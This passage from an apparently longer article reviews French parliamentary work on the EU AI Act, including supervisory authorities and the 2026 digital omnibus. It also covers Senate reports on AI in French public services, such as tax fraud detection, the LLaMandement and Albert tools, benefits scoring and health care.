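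Presenting the text in *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle*, Le Grip (2023) argued that any regulation of foundation models should rest on proven risks, and that excessive constraints could prevent an AI industry from emerging. Manuel Bompard, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, objected that rights should come before flexible rules for companies. The opinion also raised copyright and generative AI, which the Senate's resolution had not mentioned.

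The European Commission (2024) replied to the Assembly on 3 April 2024, almost four months after the deal on the Act and too late to affect the negotiations. It welcomed the idea of a later revision and said that the Act provided for regular reviews. The opinion itself had little time to change anything, because it was adopted only three weeks before the final negotiations.

### France's choice of supervisors

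The Senate had recommended the CNIL as France's supervisor for the Act, but the government preferred to divide the work. In September 2025, two directorates of the economy ministry, the DGCCRF (consumer protection and fraud) and the DGE (business policy), published the plan in *Autorités françaises pour l'AI Act*. According to the overview *EU AI Act Implementation*, the plan involves 17 authorities. The CNIL would cover 15 types of AI use, the DGCCRF 14, and Arcom, the regulator of broadcasting and online media, 7.

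The CNIL would have the largest share of supervision, including many of the most sensitive areas. It would supervise high-risk systems in employment, schools, policing and border control, and would share supervision of those used in democratic processes with Arcom. The financial regulator would cover financial services, and France's highest courts would oversee AI used by judicial authorities. The chart *French Market Surveillance Authorities* (2025) also lists the CNIL as solely responsible for enforcing five of the Act's bans, including those on emotion recognition and live biometric identification by the police.

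However, the DGCCRF rather than the CNIL would become the single point of contact, and the DGE would represent France on the European Board, according to Goodwin's *French Governance of the European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025). Companies would still have the one point of contact that the rapporteurs wanted, but several authorities could supervise them.

The plan depended on Parliament passing a bill, and France missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its supervisors. It had still not named them in early 2026, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. It had only designated the CNIL, the DGCCRF and the Defender of Rights as authorities that protect fundamental rights, a separate role under Article 77. CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025*, published in May 2026, describes this role as one of alert and control over high-risk systems. The CNIL still expected further powers during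 the year.

### The liability directive and the digital omnibus

The Senate's resolution cited the proposed AI liability directive in its preamble but made no request about it. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to obtain evidence and prove fault in court. The Commission announced in its 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

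The EU amended the Act in 2026. The European Commission had proposed amendments on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The final regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review, six days before most high-risk rules would have started to apply.

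The main dates are now:

- 2 August 2026: the Commission can penalise companies that break the transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content, as reported by Boero (2026), in *Très attendu, le Règlement européen sur l'IA entre en application*.
- 2 December 2026: generative AI systems already on the market before August must mark their output in a machine-readable format, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Two new bans also apply, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) notes.
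- 2 December 2027: the rules apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing.
- 2 August 2028: the rules apply to high-risk AI built into products. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) gives both high-risk dates.

The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by noting that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up supervision and conformity assessment. France was one of those states. The Sénat had wanted the Act to enter into force as early as possible, but in December 2026 the duties for high-risk systems are still a year away, so many of the requests it won have not yet taken effect.

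The omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category. AI in a product now counts as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, but not if it only makes the product more convenient or efficient. The senators had asked for this kind of precision in Annex III, not in the rules on products.

Other changes conflict with the Senate's position. The Commission can now use delegated acts to limit some duties for products if sector-specific law protects people equally well. In 2023 the senators objected to a similar power over the definition of AI.

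The two new bans cover AI that generates realistic intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell systems intended for these purposes. They also may not sell a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such material unless it has reasonable safeguards.

### Morin-Desailly's later criticism

Of the four rapporteurs, Morin-Desailly did the most visible further work on the Act. She and Florence Blatrix Contat wrote a report in March 2025, and the related Senate resolution called for strict application of EU digital law. In May 2026 she and Karine Daniel examined the omnibus. Pellevat and Schalck were still on the committee but were not rapporteurs for either text.

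Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026), in *L'omnibus numérique européen*, accepted the delay because fixed dates gave companies more legal certainty, but they also saw it as a relative failure of EU decision-making. Negotiators had agreed on the AI part less than four months after the French translation appeared, and the Commission had not published an impact assessment. The senators feared that such haste let the digital industry dictate the rules.

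In their draft resolution, *Proposition de résolution européenne sur la proposition de règlement du Parlement européen*, Morin-Desailly and Daniel (2026) objected to giving the Commission's AI Office exclusive powers over certain systems based on general-purpose models. They would have preferred national authorities to be free to act unless the AI Office took over a case. They also regretted that machinery would leave the Act's scope and that the rules on marking AI-generated content would come later.

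Morin-Desailly had become more cautious about data and testing since 2023. The 2023 resolution supported letting providers use sensitive data to correct bias, with safeguards. The omnibus extended this permission to other providers and to organisations that use AI. Morin-Desailly and Daniel considered the looser rules dangerous. They accepted sandboxes but urged care with real-world tests of high-risk systems in areas such as health, and wanted data protection authorities to take part.

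They also returned to the subject of the environment, which the 2023 resolution had sought to add to the high-risk list. This time they asked the Commission to consider targets for reducing AI's energy consumption, in addition to the existing duty to report it.

Copyright had meanwhile become a Senate priority, and the Senate's culture committee published a report on AI and creative works in July 2025. In April 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would presume AI providers had used cultural works. Morin-Desailly and Daniel supported the bill.

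The draft resolution of May 2026 also regretted that negotiators had failed to agree on a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but the regulation adopted that summer contains such a ban.

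## The reports on AI in public services

In 2024 the foresight delegation turned to the French state's own use of AI, in a series called *L'IA et l'avenir du service public* ("AI and the future of public services"). Minutes published by the Assemblée nationale record how the delegation announced it, a week before the first report. AI, it said, could make public services more efficient and also more human. Five reports followed in under a year:

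- 2 April 2024: tax, benefits and fraud, by Didier Rambaud and Sylvie Vermeillet;
- 21 May 2024: health, by Christian Redon-Sarrazy and Anne Ventalon (2024), *IA et santé*;
- 30 October 2024: education, by Christian Bruyen and Bernard Fialaire, the Sénat's *IA et éducation* (2024);
- 13 February 2025: local services, by Amel Gacquerre and Jean-Jacques Michau, the Sénat's *IA, territoires et proximité* (2025);
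- February 2025: the environment, by Jean-Baptiste Blanc, Nadège Havet and Christine Lavarde.

*Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024) is a parliamentary report from the same period but does not belong to the series. Deputy Alexandre Sabatou and senators Patrick Chaize and Corinne Narassiguin wrote it for OPECST, the office through which both chambers assess science and technology. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 198* (2024) gives the report the title "ChatGPT, et après ?" ("ChatGPT, and then what?"). According to the *Compte rendu*, the governing bodies of both chambers had asked for the report, which is rare.

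### Trials that avoid the case file

Rambaud and Vermeillet studied five bodies: the tax directorate (DGFiP), customs, and the funds that pay pensions (Cnav), pay family benefits (Cnaf) and collect social security contributions (Urssaf). Conventional software has long calculated taxes and benefits from figures, but officials spend their days working with text such as letters, supporting documents, case law and internal instructions. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can process that text, so the rapporteurs expected generative AI to affect work that earlier software had not.

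The hope that AI could make public services more human rests on the same ability. A model could explain a complicated procedure in simple words, translate a form into a claimant's language or help someone write an appeal. The rapporteurs were thinking of the tax directorate's earlier move online, during which it cut 30,000 jobs in fifteen years, a quarter of its staff. Some users and officials felt that the service had become less human.

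After ChatGPT appeared, Urssaf identified 60 possible uses of generative AI and Cnaf 167, figures that reflect interest more than progress. Almost all the ideas were for office tasks common to any organisation, such as summarising and translating. The rapporteurs complained that administrations sometimes relabelled older projects as AI because the word was fashionable.

The rapporteurs saw more promise in using AI to write software. The tax directorate employs 5,200 IT staff and runs almost 700 applications, many of them old. AI could help translate programs from obsolete languages into modern ones. But the state barred its developers from using assistants such as GitHub Copilot. The rapporteurs, who urge caution elsewhere, called this ban unthinkable because it drove staff to use the tools in secret and put off recruits, whom the state already struggled to attract.

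### LLaMandement and Albert

The most advanced project dealt with parliamentary amendments. During the budget debate, ministers need briefing notes on every amendment, and officials usually have only a few hours to write them. For the 2024 budget, members tabled 5,400 amendments in the National Assembly and 3,700 in the Senate. For each one, officials had to look up the responsible office in a spreadsheet, search for similar amendments, summarise the text and draft the government's position.

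The tax directorate's tool, LLaMandement, automates everything except the last step. Vermeillet told the delegation that assigning the amendments now took 15 minutes instead of six to ten hours. Only the summaries use generative AI. The tool produces them with Llama 2, an open model from Meta that the team trained further on amendments and briefing notes from the previous budget. The other automated steps use much older matching techniques, so a good part of the time saved does not come from generative AI. Two people did most of the development in under six months.

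Rambaud and Vermeillet saw LLaMandement as proof that the technology could handle complex legal text. They also acknowledged that it helps only a few dozen people once or twice a year, and that newer general models could summarise an amendment better without extra training.

The government's digital directorate, Dinum, designed the chatbot Albert for advisers at France services, a network of some 2,600 offices where people get help with administrative procedures. It used Mistral 7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI, trained further on official questions and answers and hosted on the state's own servers. Advisers would consult Albert and pass on its answers to members of the public, who could not use it themselves.

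The rapporteurs accepted this arrangement for the time being, because chatbots still made things up, but they objected to the choice of model. They argued that Albert's material was public, so there was little to protect, and that larger models performed far better without costly retraining. They warned that "sovereignty at any price" could backfire. The argument is sensible, but their comparison mistakenly gives GPT-4 1.7 billion billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a million times the usual unofficial estimate. Their list of witnesses does not include Dinum, so it gives no sign that Albert's developers had a chance to defend their choice.

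An earlier Dinum chatbot, based on Anthropic's Claude 2, helped officials answer comments users left online. The government first welcomed the results, then stopped talking about them. The rapporteurs doubted that the tool had been worth building, because it helped with a marginal task and gave users no direct help.

The report's central criticism is that none of these tools opens an individual's file. The rapporteurs described three further stages. First, an assistant would read the file, so that people no longer had to give the same information to several offices. It would then complete procedures for them, for example after they lost a job. Finally, the state would question why each form existed and abolish it where possible. This last stage depends more on changing the law and reorganising the administration than on AI.

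### Swimming pools and parcels

The rapporteurs thought fraud detection offered the clearest benefits. The tax directorate has used data mining, the large-scale cross-checking of its records, since the mid-2010s. By 2023, data mining prompted about half of all tax checks, but those checks accounted for only €2 billion of the €15.2 billion in tax and penalties the directorate claimed. The share of checks on individuals that led to a reassessment had stayed at around 55% since 2018.

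Rambaud and Vermeillet attributed the gap partly to simple methods. Most of the cross-checks follow fixed rules, and the directorate's machine learning mainly recognises known kinds of fraud. Another reason may be that the largest claims can come from long disputes with multinationals, where, as the rapporteurs noted, legal argument matters more than figures. Better algorithms for choosing whom to check would not necessarily close that gap. It is also unclear whether data mining catches a larger share of fraud, because France has no rigorous estimate of how much there is.

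Only two projects used deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress in AI, which relies on layered artificial neural networks. The first, *Foncier innovant*, looks for buildings and swimming pools that owners have not declared for property tax. An algorithm outlines them in public aerial photographs, and the tax directorate compares the outlines with its land register and planning records. An official checks every discrepancy before the directorate invites the owner to correct the declaration.

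A trial in nine *départements* in 2022 found more than 20,000 taxable swimming pools (Vermeillet gave the delegation a figure of 23,000) and brought local authorities about €10 million. The project cost €24 million. The written report says that the sums claimed had already covered the investment almost twice over, which seems to rely on Vermeillet's estimate of €43 million for the extension to all of mainland France. The project still looks like a good investment, because a pool found once remains taxable in later years.

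The second project, customs' *100 % scanning*, analyses X-ray images of parcels to detect cannabis and cocaine. The algorithm was ready in April 2024, but customs still had to buy scanners and install them in parcel centres. The report gives a precision of about 80%, which would mean that four out of five alarms are right. Vermeillet gave a different measure, saying that the algorithm spotted the drugs in 80% of cases, which would mean that it misses one drug parcel in five.

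The difference matters because so few parcels contain drugs. Suppose one in a thousand does, and the software flags 80% of those and 1% of harmless parcels. Customs officers would then open twelve or thirteen harmless parcels for every one with drugs. The report gives no rate of false alarms, so its "excellent" results are hard to judge.

The rapporteurs were more worried that the software would work too well. If similar software scanned every shipping container and found a hundred times more drugs, customs and the courts could not cope, and trade would move to ports with laxer checks. The state would have to decide openly how much cocaine it was willing to let in to keep its ports competitive. At present, customs has limited means, so some cocaine gets through without anyone having to defend a decision to allow it. The rapporteurs did not offer an answer, but the argument is one of the most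 original in the report.

### The family benefits algorithm

The report is less convincing on social security. Since 2011 the family benefits offices have used an algorithm to decide which of 13.8 million households their inspectors should visit. It computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from about forty criteria, based on past cases with irregularities. In 2021 it selected 70% of home visits, though home visits were only a small fraction of all checks.

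La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and the anti-poverty organisation ATD Quart Monde accused the algorithm of discriminating against the most vulnerable. Rambaud and Vermeillet found this hard to accept, because the benefits go to vulnerable people by definition. But the algorithm selects among claimants using data such as whether someone is a single parent or out of work, so it can still single out the most vulnerable of them.

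The rapporteurs conceded that choosing the criteria involved discretion. They suggested that unsupervised learning, in which the machine finds patterns without labelled examples, would remove the problem and be "more objective" in a sense. It would not remove the problem, because people would still choose the data and the patterns found could still pick out single parents. Officials would also find the result harder to explain, a serious legal difficulty according to the same report.

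The algorithm's results were a better defence of its use. Half of the visits it selected led to a demand for repayment, but 27% led to a payment to the claimant. The same technology can find people who receive less than they are due, so giving it up would also deprive some poor households of money they are owed.

### Confidentiality, reliability and explainability

Rambaud and Vermeillet wanted the state to meet three challenges before it used generative AI on a large scale. One was confidentiality, where they thought existing law already protected tax, medical and other personal data. The open questions were technical, above all who controlled the models and the computers that ran them.

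The rapporteurs would not allow closed models to process sensitive data, or let the state train models on internal records in a cloud it did not control. They would accept commercial products, including ChatGPT, for translation, summaries or trials with anonymised data. The swimming pool project already followed this approach, with Google's cloud processing the public photographs while the tax records stayed on the tax directorate's own machines. The state would need its own graphics processors for more sensitive work. The American company Nvidia dominated the market for these processors, and the rapporteurs suggested that the tax directorate share its processing capacity with other bodies.

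Reliability is a problem because language models generate probable answers, which are sometimes false. The rapporteurs therefore divided tasks into two groups. AI could handle language and look for signs of fraud, but conventional software should continue to calculate taxes and decide who qualifies for a benefit. This division doesn't account for chatbots that explain the rules to claimants, which is a language task, but one where a wrong answer may stop someone from applying. Albert would do this kind of work, which is a good reason to keep an adviser between it and the claimant.

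Explainability was the hardest challenge, because nobody can fully trace how a neural network reaches a particular answer. When an answer has legal effects, this opacity conflicts with the constitutional principles of equality before the law, the clarity and accessibility of the law, and the right to an effective remedy.

The rapporteurs nevertheless rejected a ban on all AI systems that cannot be fully explained. They argued that a judge's decision also has a subjective part that nobody can inspect, and that a machine that diagnoses breast cancer better than a doctor is useful even if it is a black box. Neither comparison shows that such systems are acceptable for decisions about benefits or taxes. A judge usually has to give reasons that a higher court can review, and a biopsy can confirm or refute a diagnosis. Someone who loses a benefit needs reasons to contest the decision.

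The report's compromise was the principle of human primacy, under which AI may suggest but a person decides. This is already the rule in tax fraud cases, where no check or reassessment can rest on automated processing alone. The principle depends on officials' ability to disagree with the AI, which takes time, but saving time is also one of the report's aims for AI.

### Savings, staff and the law

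The report states that productivity gains must turn into budget savings and that the government should say so openly. The rapporteurs wrote that this would not necessarily cut employment, because tasks would disappear while occupations changed. Vermeillet went further in the meeting and said that some occupations would disappear.

Lavarde raised a problem that job counts do not show. One service, which she did not name, had told senators that AI now handled all the easy files and left its staff only the difficult ones. Gacquerre thought this strain deserved more study. Stéphane Sautarel asked about cultural resistance, and whether the public sector could pay the specialists it needed. Vermeillet answered that officials seemed satisfied to keep the complex cases. However, the rapporteurs had heard from managers and data scientists, and their witness list includes no trade union or group representing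 claimants.

Havet asked whether the social security bodies really wanted to make progress. Vermeillet thought they were reluctant and rejected the sensitivity of their data as an excuse, since tax data are sensitive too. Rambaud admitted some frustration with the tight timetable and called the report a first draft. The delegation adopted it unanimously.

To protect fundamental rights, Rambaud and Vermeillet wanted the existing limits on fraud detection to apply to AI too. Under these limits, the law must expressly authorise each cross-check of data and define which data it uses, for what purpose and for how long, usually after an opinion from the CNIL. Parliament can relax the limits, as it did in the budget law for 2024. The Constitutional Council and the CNIL had restricted the automatic collection of social media posts to content visible without an account, and that law lifted the restriction.

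The report also called for more resources for the CNIL. A government-appointed commission on AI had proposed adding support for innovation to the CNIL's mandate. The written report set this proposal aside, describing it as less widely supported, but Rambaud told his colleagues that he agreed with giving the CNIL a broader mandate. The CNIL is not on the list of witnesses.

The rapporteurs expected the AI Act to have little effect on tax and benefits. Their one concern was its ban on social scoring, which on a very broad reading could cover any system that scores a person's file. They called that reading unthinkable because it would cover even penalty points on a driving licence. This is a poor example, since a fixed scale of penalty points does not need AI. They also did not discuss a more relevant part of the Act, the list of high-risk systems, which includes those that public authorities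 use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The assistant they hoped for, with access to individual case files, could easily fall under the rules for high-risk systems.

### Health: the assisted doctor

Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon found many experiments in health care but little routine use outside medical imaging. Many of the tools they described were not generative AI. They cited a regional television report that software for reading X-rays of suspected fractures had cut emergency department waiting times at Rennes University Hospital by 30%, but they did not say how often the software was wrong.

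Their evidence on breast cancer screening is stronger. In MASAI, a Swedish study, using AI for the first reading of mammograms increased the number of cancers found without increasing false alarms, and greatly reduced radiologists' workload. Adding AI as an extra reader also increased the number of cancers found in another Swedish study and a Hungarian one. The rapporteurs concluded that a person and a machine together would probably do better than either alone.

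The rapporteurs feared a "robot doctor" and preferred a professional who uses AI as an additional instrument, like a stethoscope. They examined human control more closely than the first report had. Guillaume Assié, a professor of medicine, warned that a diagnostic aid that works well can quickly turn into automatic diagnosis. Doctors who rarely see the machine fail will tend to trust it, and may lose the skill to notice its errors. Responsibility would also shift from the doctor to the software supplier. The rapporteurs therefore wanted doctors to know the limits and biases of AI tools, and patients to know when their doctor uses one.

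The health report also raised a concern about health insurance, which spreads the cost of illness across everyone. If AI could predict each person's risks precisely, insurers might charge the sick more. In its 2023 resolution, the Senate had asked for systems that set insurance premiums to be on the AI Act's high-risk list, but the health report did not repeat this request.

The main practical obstacle was access to data. French researchers waited 18 months on average between starting a project and receiving health data, longer than in the United States, Israel or Singapore. A simplified procedure that did not need the CNIL's opinion covered 72% of requests. In the other cases, the CNIL had two months to decide, renewable once. Delivering data from the national health database after authorisation took another 10 to 12 months. The rapporteurs asked for common technical standards, model contracts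 between hospitals and developers, and wider use of the simplified procedures, without weakening the principles of data protection.

Dependence on a foreign supplier was a concern in health. The Health Data Hub, the national platform that gives researchers access to health data, had stored the data with Microsoft since 2019. The servers were in France, but American law could require the company to give data to the US authorities. In early 2024, the CNIL nevertheless approved Microsoft to host another of the platform's databases for three years, because no European provider offered an adequate service. Redon-Sarrazy and Ventalon wanted the state to speed up work on a secure sovereign cloud, which they did not expect to be ready before the end of 2025.

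The health report welcomed the AI Act, which treats systems that control access to health care as high-risk and leaves research tools outside its scope, but it overstated the penalties. It said that suppliers of high-risk systems who broke the rules faced maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of turnover, and that this would encourage high ethical standards. Those maximums apply to banned practices, as Rambaud and Vermeillet had correctly reported. The limit for breaches of the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3%. Smaller fines deter companies only if they expect to be caught, so the health report's request for more investigators and experts at the CNIL matters more.

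The rapporteurs also recommended teaching medical and paramedical students about AI and its ethics, and giving working professionals further training. The AI commission had proposed investing €5 billion over five years, and the rapporteurs wanted a significant share to go to health. They also asked for a dedicated hospital budget to buy and maintain software. Grants could pay for a trial, but suppliers often charged for each use, and hospitals had no lasting source of money to cover those charges.
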